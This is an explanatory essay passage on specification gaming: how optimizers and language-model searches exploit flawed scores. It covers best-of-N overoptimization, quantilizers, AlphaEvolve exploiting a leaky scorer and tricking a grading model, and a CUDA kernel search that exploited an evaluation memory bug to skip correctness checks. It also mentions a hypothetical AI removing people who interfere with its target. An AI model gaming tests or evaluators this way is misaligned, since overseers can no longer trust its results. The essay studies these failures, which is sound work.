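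"Often" is accurate because maximizing a score doesn't push variables unconnected to it toward extremes. The most filling diet, for example, could be served on plates of any color. Salt went to an extreme because the cubes contained both salt and the dry weight that the program was maximizing. So the variables to worry about are those that a plan can sacrifice for a better score.

The statement can also fail if the score has diminishing returns. Suppose a person divides 10 units between two foods, x and y. If the score is 3x + 2y, the best split is 10 units of x and none of y. If it is 3 log x + 2 log y, so that each doubling of x adds the same amount, the best split is 6 and 4. Mathematicians call the second score concave and its peak an interior optimum, because the peak lies inside the range. A score like this would have given Dantzig more variety, since the 200th bouillon cube would have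 added very little. But it still ignores any quantity it leaves out, such as salt, so if x is very salty, 6 units may still be too much.

A more reliable exception is a score that penalizes large changes in every variable people care about. If the penalties match what people want, the highest-scoring plan is the best one, however odd it looks. Listing all those variables might be possible for a diet but is very hard for a hospital.

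Asking for an ordinary amount instead of a maximum doesn't remove the problem, as the agent that kept refilling the cauldron showed. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* explains why, using the example of an AI with a target of 15 widgets, the number that efficient methods normally produce.

Suppose its score is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets, so that it loses points for missing the target in either direction. Production varies at random, and the expected score works out as

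−variance(w) − (mean(w) − 15)².

Efficient production makes the second term zero. After that, the AI can improve its score only by reducing the variance, for instance by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. If efficient production averages 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 2, it scores −4. A plan that always makes 14 widgets scores higher, at −1, even though it never hits the target.

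How far a plan goes in this direction depends on whether the score includes the cost of making the outcome more certain. The hospital asked for the cheapest plan, so a plan with enormous spare capacity would score badly. But turning patients away in busy winters costs nothing and would keep the average wait very steady.

### Whether language models answer the intended question

Dantzig's computer had a table of numbers and no information about what salt does to people. Language models have learned from a great deal of text about salt, so it would be surprising if one recommended 200 bouillon cubes today. So one can object that literal objectives are out of date. Karnofsky's loop depended on a function that interprets a request about as well as a person would, and perhaps we now have one.

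This is a good objection, but models still miss some very simple requirements. In February 2026, a question spread on social media asking whether a person who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. In a later evaluation of 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

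*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the distance to the car wash to test whether models that recommend driving account for the need to have the car there or treat driving as the safe answer. Of the seven openly available models tested, six recommended walking at 100 meters and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh correctly recommended driving at every distance, but it favored walking only weakly even for a coffee shop 10 meters away. In all seven, the need to bring the car made driving a somewhat more likely recommendation but did not determine the answer.

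The researchers then wrote 100 pairs of questions that differed by a few words, such as "lamp" instead of "couch", so that a hidden requirement applied in one version and not in the other. When the requirement applied, ten models chose the right action 80% to 100% of the time, compared with 96% for human raters. When it didn't, they still chose the cautious action in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for the raters. These scores are fairly good, but the models only had to choose between two labeled options, one of which was right, and a person who asks for a plan doesn't provide such options.

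Models did much worse when they had to notice the problem and reject the request. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with figures added to prompt a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the flaw and declined in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in less than 30%. The test included only requests that had already fooled a strong model, so everyday failure rates are probably much lower.

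Their more useful finding is that models often have the relevant knowledge and don't use it. GLM-5.1 went ahead with the request in 86% of the cases where it had recognized the flaw. Models that had gone along with a flawed request could often give the right answer when the researchers removed the task and asked about the underlying fact.

Better prompts help in some conditions. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the car-wash question right 100 times out of 100 with a short prompt that structured its reasoning, and it mentioned the need to bring the car every time. When the same instructions were inside a longer prompt of the kind used in commercial products, it got 0 out of 20 right with one version and 6 out of 20 with another. Li and colleagues also tested prompts on their paired questions, and only one of the twelve comparisons they had planned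 in advance showed an improvement.

Requests for work usually leave out more than the car-wash question does. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave 16 models 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. One request was to delete old documents to free up space. Deleting the largest old files frees the most space, but some of them may belong to active projects or have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks and on average met about 73% of the requirements in a task. Here too the researchers had selected hard cases by dropping any task that all their test models passed. The models often failed because they acted without first looking up available information.

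*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks and on versions of them in which the goal, the background information or the constraints were vague or missing. When everything was stated, the agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%. When the constraints were left out, they completed the task in 77.5% of runs but kept to those same constraints in only 4.7%. A person might also have broken many of these rules, since the request no longer mentioned them.

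Agents also find a missing constraint harder to notice than a missing goal. Completion fell to 13.8% when the goal was missing, partly because agents stopped to ask what the user wanted, but they seldom asked when the constraints were missing. The researchers estimate that if users had answered every question the agents did ask, only 3.2% of the runs with missing constraints would have finished the task within those constraints.

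Research tools that only return a report have a weakness similar to that of these agents. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues compared the first and final versions of 203 questions that three junior researchers had put to such a tool. In 176 cases, the final version added information missing from the first, most often the scope, such as a period or a country. When the team removed this kind of information from standard test questions, the reports met the original need significantly less well, although their citations supported their claims about as well as before. The tools often didn't detect that information was missing, and when they did, they often went ahead without asking for it.

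The models filled the gaps with assumptions from their training, which are usually conventional. This may produce a report about the wrong decade, but probably not an answer involving 500 gallons of vinegar. Even the car-wash mistake is conventional, because walking is normally the sensible way to travel 50 meters. The objection is therefore partly right, since current models miss what people meant mostly by giving an ordinary answer. A program that generates thousands of plans and keeps the highest-scoring one may stop giving ordinary answers, depending on how hard it searches.

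### Constraints that nobody thought of

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that people's omissions aren't random, because they often leave out what seems obvious. Dantzig's doctor, for example, didn't write down a limit on salt because it seemed too obvious. If models improve until they read every request as a sensible person would, they can fill in such omissions.

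But a reader can't recover a constraint that the person asking never had in mind. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes Stigler's warning that the body no doubt needed nutrients that nobody had discovered yet. Chemists isolated vitamin B12 three years after his article appeared, so even a perfect understanding of his intentions would not have added it to his nine requirements.

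Ordinary diets offer some protection against this kind of ignorance, because a varied diet that people have lived on for a long time probably supplies things that nobody has listed. According to Stigler, the low-cost diets that dieticians recommended cost two or three times as much as his because they allowed for taste, variety and custom. A corner solution drops most of the foods and whatever else they were supplying. In the small case with flour and lard, the cheapest diet has no mixed meals, so it also lacks any vitamin C they would have supplied.

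The hospital could have this problem even with a tool that understands its managers perfectly. The managers want a shorter average wait for everyone who needs surgery. The tool proposes doing the quickest operations first, so that the same surgeons can treat 667 patients a month instead of 500. The hospital turns nobody away and the average wait falls, but people who need long operations, such as hip replacements, wait longer and longer. The managers hadn't thought about the order of the operations, because the hospital had always treated people in order of arrival.

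A knowledgeable model might foresee this and warn them, which would improve on their question. But it can't look up what they would want, because they may never have decided how much longer one patient should wait so that several others can be treated sooner.

### What to put in the question

Dantzig discovered his limits one menu at a time. A user can do some of this work in advance. Huang and colleagues advise people to begin with what the system may do and which data it may use, because agents rarely ask about that, and then to state the result they need and the information required to produce it. The hospital's managers might write:

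> Find the cheapest plan that cuts the average wait to three months within a year, counting everyone whose doctor refers them for surgery. Nobody may wait more than twelve months. Keep the current rules on who qualifies for surgery, and do not reduce emergency care. For each plan, estimate the effects on people who need long operations, on staff hours and on neighboring hospitals.

The first sentence now includes the people the original question left out. The second limits how long the hospital can put off hip replacements to the wait that the last person on the list faces today. The third specifies what to leave unchanged. The last is a request for side effects. These won't change the ranking of the plans unless they are also part of the score, but listing them gives the managers something to object to.

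Limits often reappear as values in the answer, as the cap on flour did. If the managers write a limit of twelve months, some patients may well wait exactly twelve months, so the managers should choose a number they could defend to those patients.

Instructions to leave things unchanged can also prevent problems that nobody has foreseen. Dantzig could have told the computer to limit every food to twice the amount he already ate. That would have excluded the vinegar, the 200 cubes, the bran and the molasses, even if he had known nothing about salt. It would also have excluded any diet very different from his own, which is a drawback for somebody who wants new ideas. People hoping for something like Move 37 have to allow bigger changes and then check the answer more carefully.

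Wu and colleagues found that models often fail to apply a requirement during a task even though they can state it when asked. The managers could therefore first ask the model what would make a plan for shorter waits unacceptable, and then request the plan. Judging by the results of Li and colleagues, some of the limits the model lists won't apply to this hospital, and the managers will have to cross them out.

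## Setting how hard the tool searches

Once the managers have written their question, they have to decide how many plans the tool should write. If it writes 1,000 instead of one, they can choose the plan with the highest score. AI researchers call this best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidates. A larger N makes the candidates more likely to include an excellent plan, but also more likely to include a bad plan with a misleadingly high score.

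### The optimizer's curse

People who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to disappoint them, even if their estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this tendency in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person choosing expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With 30 options, she would expect about 2.

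Real plans differ in quality, so suppose their true values, T, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The tool can calculate only a score, S = T + E, where E is a normally distributed error, independent of T, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. The variance of the score is then 1 + s². The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 1,000 plans averages 3.24 × √(1 + s²).

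Only part of that score is real. For normal variables, the expected true value at a given score is the score times Cov(T, S) / Var(S). Because the error is unrelated to T, Cov(T, S) is just Var(T), which is 1. This gives

expected true value = score / (1 + s²).

| Standard deviation of the error | Plans searched | Winning score | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
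| 3 | 1,000 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

When the error is 3, it makes up nine tenths of the winning score. The winner scores more than twice as high as the winner with an error of 1, but its actual value is less than half as high.

The last row shows how little a much longer search adds. The best of N draws averages at most √(2 log N) standard deviations, which grows very slowly with N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this standard result in its analysis of best-of-N sampling. The true value still rises, from 1.0 to 1.5. In this model the managers get a worse plan than they expected, but searching more never makes the plan worse on average.

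If the managers know that the error has a standard deviation of 3, they can avoid the disappointment by dividing every score by 10. They will then expect 1.0 from the winner, which is what they will get on average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It can change which plan wins only if some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a familiar plan with a score of 3 and an error of 0.5 shrinks to 2.4, while an exotic plan with a score of 5 and an error of 3 shrinks to 0.5, so the familiar plan now ranks first.

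### Errors that grow at the extremes

Shrinkage works here because the errors are random and follow the same pattern for high scores as for low ones. Suppose instead that a plan with a score of x has a true value of x − x²/10. The true value is 0.9 at a score of 1, peaks at 2.5 at a score of 5, returns to zero at 10, and falls to −7.5 at 15. Someone who had checked only ordinary plans with scores around 1 would conclude that a plan is worth about nine tenths of its score, and would expect 13.5 from the plan that scores 15.

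The hospital's original request had this kind of error, because its score left out the people the hospital turned away. Under ordinary plans the hospital turns away hardly anyone, so a shorter average wait on the list does mean that patients get surgery sooner. But when the hospital closes the list, the score leaves out everyone who newly needs surgery. No amount of data on ordinary plans would have revealed this error.

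Subtracting a large penalty from uncertain scores, a long-established statistical method, helps when the program can identify which scores are uncertain. It does little to prevent the program from closing the list, because the effect on the average wait is about the easiest prediction in the whole search. A score can have little uncertainty and still measure the wrong thing.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use names for the two problems taken from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Regressional Goodhart is the random error in the table above. Extremal Goodhart is the breakdown of the link between score and value in unusual cases. Their example is a scoring program that learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keeps rewarding length well past the point where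 it helps. They point out that random errors like those in the table would never make the true value fall as the score rises, so a fall must have another cause.

### Measurements of over-optimization

To see whether such a fall happens in practice, researchers need to know the true value of thousands of answers, and paying people to judge them all is expensive. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. A reward model is a program that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained much smaller reward models on most of these labels, then used them to pick the best of up to 60,000 answers to the same question.

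The gold score rose and then fell, while the small models' own scores kept rising. Larger reward models and more data led to better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small models learned almost nothing.

The gold score under best-of-N followed the formula d × (α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model. The distance d measures how far the selection has moved from a single random answer, and equals √(log N − (N − 1)/N). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the best N were 20, the benefit of searching would be gone by an N of roughly 10,000.

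As the researchers acknowledge, this experiment can't show whether the gold model is wrong about what people want. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) avoids this problem by using test questions with known answers, from school mathematics, competition mathematics and general knowledge. Best-of-N sampling again raised the reward model's score, but at large N the answers became less accurate.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows how the rise and fall come about with a small calculation that uses no language model, only five possible outputs with known probabilities and values. The score overrates two bad outputs that are rare. With a few candidates, the bad outputs seldom appear, and choosing by score works fairly well among the rest, so the average true value rises from 0.31 to about 0.68. With thousands of candidates, the bad output with the highest score is nearly always among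 them and is selected, so the average true value falls toward 0.10.

How far a tool can safely search depends on how much data its scoring model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to train smaller scoring models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested each smaller model on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the gold score at the best-performing N, the number of answers searched per question.

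In their theory, the gain over a random answer is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the amount of selection (about log N − 1), M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the second term, more searching can't raise the limit. The number of candidates should therefore grow no faster than the number of comparisons.

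The best gold scores grew roughly with √log M, as the theory predicts. A curve based on log M fits the smallest model's scores almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves rise very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 11%.

Some training methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same over-optimization in these methods. Correcting for the models' habit of writing long answers didn't fix it and may have made it worse.

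*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defends best-of-N, arguing that it performs well if we judge it by how often its answer beats a competing one instead of by the average value of its answers. That standard is reasonable for a chatbot but poor for the hospital, because it treats a disastrous plan the same as one that is slightly worse than its rival.

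In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, an extremely capable AI that maximizes a fixed score for outcomes will do worse than one that acts at random, unless its designers have supplied an enormous amount of information about what they want. An AI that acts at random is too incompetent to do much damage. One of their conditions is that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, which is plainly false for hospitals. They extend the proof to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, but learning about one group still doesn't help predict the value of another.

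They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little the designers have conveyed about what they want, optimizing some score by some limited amount does better than not optimizing at all. The proof doesn't establish what that amount is.

### Stopping at "good enough"

One way to limit the search is to stop at the first plan that is good enough, which economists call satisficing. The hospital could accept the first plan that costs less than a million dollars and cuts the average wait to three months. Closing the waiting list would meet both conditions, and so would many other extreme plans, because a threshold excludes only plans that score too low.

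The plan a satisficing program returns depends on where it searches first, and it may find a simple plan, such as closing the list, early in the search. It might also accept the plan "run a scheduling program that minimizes the average wait, and do whatever it recommends", which would bring back the maximizing that the threshold was meant to avoid.

The research project SatisfIA has a stricter proposal, in which programs try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, whereas a satisficer would accept anything above it. There is a way to hit the target if the program's predictions are correct and the target lies between the lowest and highest expected values the program could achieve.

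A bad way to meet a target on average is to choose at random between the two extremes. In the project's example, a program told to restore the Earth's average temperature randomly causes either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the average comes out right. The project's own method mixes more moderate actions. At each step, it pairs an action that would fall short of the target or just meet it with one that would meet or exceed it.

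A maximizer usually has only one best plan, but many plans can hit a target. The designers want to use that freedom to choose plans that change little or behave in familiar ways. They need these extra criteria because the target alone rules out very little. For example, closing the hospital's waiting list for six months and then reopening it would bring the average wait down to exactly three months and keep it there.

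### Quantilizers

Both approaches limit the score a plan needs, but neither accounts for how unusual the plan is. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer does account for this. She proposed it in 2015 as a researcher at MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, illustrates the danger she had in mind with an AI that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

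A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan a system would produce before any selection by score. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, for example, the tool could write 10,000 plans, keep the 100 with the highest scores and return one of those at random. If q is 1, it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer.

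The post *when to use quantilization* restates Taylor's main results. The most important is a limit on hidden costs, meaning harms that the score leaves out. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, which is zero or more. The quantilizer never returns a plan from outside the top fraction. Inside it, each plan's probability goes up by a factor of 1/q, because the same plans now have to account for all of the probability. No plan's probability can therefore exceed D(a)/q, and

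expected hidden cost ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the base distribution.

Suppose one plan in a million in the base distribution is harmful. With q = 0.01, the chance of getting a harmful plan is at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. It is that high only if every harmful plan scores in the top 1%. The limit holds however bad the scoring method is, so nobody has to know which plans are harmful or why.

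Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better guarantee for the same q. If a method makes some plan more than 1/q times as likely as before, all of the hidden cost might lie in that plan. According to the post, a program can't avoid this problem by penalizing unusual plans and then choosing the one with the best total score, since it still picks a single plan whose hidden cost could be anything.

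In the earlier model with an error of 1, this protection lowers the plan's average true value from 2.3 for the best of 1,000 to about 1.9 for a plan from the top 1%.

Best-of-N sampling has a similar limit. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the N candidates, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability in the base distribution. Choosing the best of 100 plans therefore multiplies the risk by at most 100, just as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does. Best-of-N is dangerous when N is large or the base distribution is bad.

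Quantilizers also have limits. If one base plan in 100 is harmful and q = 0.01, the bound on the chance of choosing a harmful plan is 100%, which guarantees nothing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes a similar case, in which the score's largest error is on an output that was common from the start. A method that made only limited changes to the probabilities still had a true value of about 0.04, while its score was 0.87.

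Quantilizers also have trouble with ambitious goals. Suppose that only one base plan in a billion would cure cancer. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will probably return a respectable research proposal rather than a cure. To have a good chance of finding the cure, it would need a q of about one in a billion, and the bound would then allow about a billion times the risk of sampling from the base plans.

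The guarantee also weakens if the tool chooses a plan one step at a time. If it picks each of ten steps from the top tenth of ordinary steps, the complete plan may be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as in the base distribution. Hardly anyone would have taken all ten steps, even though each one looks normal.

Finally, Taylor's result assumes that effects the score leaves out can only be harmful. Ordinary plans may also do good that nobody has recorded. For example, the hospital's nurses may notice other illnesses when they phone people on the list, and the highest-scoring plans may not include those calls. *when to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be very good as well as very bad, only imitating the base distribution is guaranteed to be safe.

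### Whether human-like plans make language models safer

A language model that has learned to predict human writing looks like a ready-made base distribution. People seldom write down plans to flood a building in order to fill a cauldron, so the model should seldom propose one. This is the best reason to think that language models are safer planners than the programs that worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which searched all possible plans without favoring the ones people would think of. It is a good reason if the user asks for one plan. How well it holds up when the tool generates more depends on how common the harmful plans are:

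| Plans generated | Chance of at least one harmful plan, if one in a million is harmful | The same, if one in 50 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

If harmful plans outscore all others, these are also the chances that the tool returns one. Human-like plans protect well against strange disasters until the number of candidates approaches a million.

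They offer much less against ordinary human cheating. Managers with a target to meet often find ways to change the numbers without improving the service, and people have written a great deal about it. Nobody has measured how often a language model asked for the cheapest way to shorten a waiting list suggests restricting who can join. A rate of one in 50 is a guess, but a rate as low as one in a million would be surprising. A program that picks the cheapest of 100 such plans may well return one that restricts who can join, even though a person could have written any of the 100.

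Current models have also had a lot of training beyond imitating text. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust a model so that answers with high scores become more likely. Each round starts from the model the previous round produced, so the limit of N times the original probability no longer applies. An answer the original model would have given once in a million attempts can become the trained model's usual answer. Gao and colleagues found that a model's distance from its starting point, measured by d², increased roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-N sampling it increases only with the logarithm of N.

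Distance alone is a poor measure of danger, though, because reinforcement learning had over-optimized less than best-of-N sampling at the same distance. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods by the small reward models' scores instead, reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score at its peak. They also found that larger language models over-optimized about as much as smaller ones, so a more capable model doesn't automatically make a flawed score more dangerous. But they tested only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the scoring on purpose.

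Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In these experiments the penalty did no better than stopping training early, although the researchers warn that the result may depend on their settings.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce the benefit of generating many answers. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a drop in best-of-N quality at large N after training on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. It proposes training the model to maximize the best score among several attempts instead. That makes sense for code if the tests are good. With a score like the hospital's, it would reward the model for occasionally producing a plan with an extreme score, the kind of plan that a human-like base distribution was supposed to keep rare.

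The claim that human-like plans make language models safer is therefore strongest for a model that mostly imitates people and writes only a few plans. Each further round of training or sampling against the same flawed score weakens the claim. The developers know how much reinforcement learning a model has had, but the hospital's managers generally don't, so the managers can't assume that its first plan is one a person would have written.

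### Choosing a setting

The managers can still find out whether their score works for the plans it ranks highest. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes testing this on a set of candidates whose true quality is known. The test compares their quality with their rank and uses the result as a signal to cut the number of candidates. *Best-of-Tails* needs no such set, because it adjusts how cautiously it selects according to the shape of the highest scores. But it can't detect that the hospital's score leaves people out, because the shape of the scores doesn't show what they measure.

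To run this test, the hospital's managers might generate 1,000 plans and give some surgeons ten from the top 1%, ten from the rest of the top 10% and ten from the middle, with the scores removed. If the surgeons prefer the second group to the first, higher scores no longer mean better plans near the top, and the managers should take a plan from the second group or fix the score. Thirty plans won't reveal a disaster that occurs once in 10,000, but they are enough to expose a common trick like closing the list. If the managers then add the surgeons' grades to the score and search again, the tool will start selecting for the surgeons' mistakes as well.

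They may not need 1,000 candidates to find a plan, because weekend operations and transfers to other hospitals are familiar ideas that should appear among the first 20.

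## Checking the record: what current search tools return when the specification has a gap

The hospital's waiting list is an invented example. The closest real cases come from mathematics, programming and protein design, where researchers already use computers to generate thousands of candidates and then examine the one that scores highest. Some of these searches have returned a candidate that passed the stated test but didn't serve the test's purpose.

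Engineers encountered this problem long before language models. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on a search that evolved circuits on a real circuit board to find an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One circuit that did well on the test was in effect a radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers, and it would have had no signal to pick up away from them.

### Impossible scores

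AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical objects by writing programs. A language model makes small changes to the best programs so far, the user's scoring program runs each new version, and the highest scorers become the starting point for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 problems and reported what went wrong as well as what worked.

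Their attempt at the first problem went wrong. The problem concerns how much a function f overlaps with a copy of itself shifted sideways by a distance between 0 and 1. The score is the smallest overlap across those distances, divided by the square of the area under f. Mathematicians already had a function that scores about 0.37 and a proof that no function can score more than 0.411.

The team let AlphaEvolve suggest any function. Their scoring program estimated areas from the height of the curve at a finite number of points, and the estimate can be far off if the curve is jagged enough. They report that the search "always eventually" arrived at a highly irregular function that exploited this and scored impossibly well. They attributed the failure to their own inexperience. On similar problems, they allowed only step functions with steps of a fixed width, and the search beat the previous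 best results.

Anyone who knows the proof can tell that a score above 0.411 is wrong. A false score of 0.38 would have looked like a small discovery, and only a more exact calculation would have shown that it was false.

Another gap came from the choice of test cases. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a square grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. In the prompt, the team asked for a method that works for a grid of any size. But only the scores determined which programs survived each round, and the team scored them only on grids whose side length is a perfect square, such as 16 or 25. The search found the best possible tiling for all of those sizes. When the team ran one of the finished programs on every size, its results on the others were inconsistent.

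Sometimes the team knowingly accepted a gap to save time. On one problem they compared a fast scoring program that rounded its numbers with a slow one that used exact fractions, and called the fast one "leaky". In two side experiments, the score depended on replies from a cheap language model, and the search found programs that scored well by tricking that model. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which describes a later project with AlphaEvolve, puts designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" first among the jobs that remain for the mathematician.

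### Correct proofs of the wrong problem

Thomas Bloom's website collects more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind gave all 700 still marked "open" to Aletheia, a research system built on the company's Gemini model. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

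Aletheia's checking step passed 212 answers. Mathematicians graded them and reached a definite verdict on 200, of which 137 were wrong and 63 were correct. Only 13 of the correct answers solved the problem Erdős meant. The other 50 were valid answers to a different problem, often a trivial one.

Most of the 50 came from ambiguous terms. Nobody had given Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's site uses, so it would take a word like "completeness" in another accepted sense. In other cases, the website had copied the problem wrongly or Erdős had left something out. The team spent more time finding such mistakes and looking for already published solutions than checking the mathematics. The count was substantially higher than 13 before they did this.

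The mistake in Problem 75 went back to the original paper by Erdős. The website had copied the problem accurately from that paper, and Aletheia correctly solved it, which wasn't trivial. Outside experts then pointed out that the statement in the paper wasn't the one Erdős had intended.

The share of badly written problems could be much smaller than four fifths, even though 50 of the 63 correct answers didn't address the problem Erdős intended. Suppose a tenth of the 700 problems had an easy reading that he didn't intend, and that Aletheia could solve 70% of those but only 2% of the rest. It would return 49 correct answers to the wrong problem and about 13 to the right one, which is almost exactly what happened. I made up the percentages, but the effect is general. When the intended problem is very hard, most of the successes come from the few cases with an easy, unintended reading. Similarly,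 if the hospital's managers ask for something that no honest plan can achieve, any plan that passes will have exploited the wording.

Most of these 50 answers are not edge instantiations, because picking the wrong meaning of a word doesn't push anything to an extreme. Problem 728 is a better example. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a and b are each more than some fixed small fraction of n and

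a + b > n + C log n.

If a = b = n, both products are n! × n!, so the first divides the second. The sum a + b is then 2n, which exceeds n + C log n for large n. The problem as written therefore has a trivial solution. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems written in Lean, the source had left out an upper limit. The corrected version also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, for a second constant C′, which rules out this solution for large n.

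An earlier case became famous before anyone had clarified the problem's wording. At the end of November 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean on its own. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread that Anh Nguyễn (2025) started on a forum for Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied within an hour that somebody should first confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom checked it the same day and wrote that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

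Terence Tao, another mathematician, explained the difference in a comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. Erdős had omitted a key condition, and without it the answer follows from a known result. Nobody had noticed this until Boris Alexeev of Harmonic ran Aristotle on the problem for hours. Alexeev had said he believed that the Lean version faithfully expressed the problem on the website, and nothing in Bloom's or Tao's account contradicts him. Comparing the two versions would not have revealed the missing condition, because both lacked it.

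Bloom also pointed out that a problem can stay open for 30 years because nobody tries it. He had copied this one onto his site and moved on.

Some teams now treat these accidents as useful. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) describe a Meta system that keeps a language model working on a Lean proof until a checker accepts it or the money runs out. They gave it 236 targets from the Formal Conjectures collection that were still marked open. It settled eight and returned short disproofs of several others, which exposed errors in the formal statements. For example, the formal statement of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, lacked a necessary condition. The researchers consider finding these errors as important as the eight solutions, and the maintainers have since corrected most of the statements. An intensive search is a good way to find gaps in a specification,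 provided that you don't have to accept the first answer.

### Fast programs that skipped the work

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics chip. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels and an evolutionary search to make them faster. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software for this work.

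People outside the company couldn't reproduce these speeds, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. By February 22, a reader known as main_horse had tested the kernels and found out why. Sakana thanked this reader in a statement, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, and admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, the exploit had let kernels avoid the check that their output was correct.

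Sakana had used tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) audited KernelBench and found several weaknesses. The benchmark runs a correct kernel before the new one, so the new kernel could retrieve the correct kernel's results instead of calculating its own. It also tests kernels on random inputs, which don't affect the output for some tasks.

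One such task is relu(x − 2), which subtracts 2 from x and replaces any negative result with zero. If the test inputs are all between 0 and 1, the right output is always zero. A kernel that returns zeros without reading its input would pass, but it would be wrong for any input above 2.

Another is mean(softmax(x)). The softmax function turns n numbers into n positive shares that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A kernel that returns 1/n without calculating anything is therefore always right. Whether this answer is perverse depends on who asked and why. A programmer who needs that number quickly should be happy with it, much as AlphaGo's designers were with Move 37, but someone who set the task to measure how well a model writes kernels would reject it.

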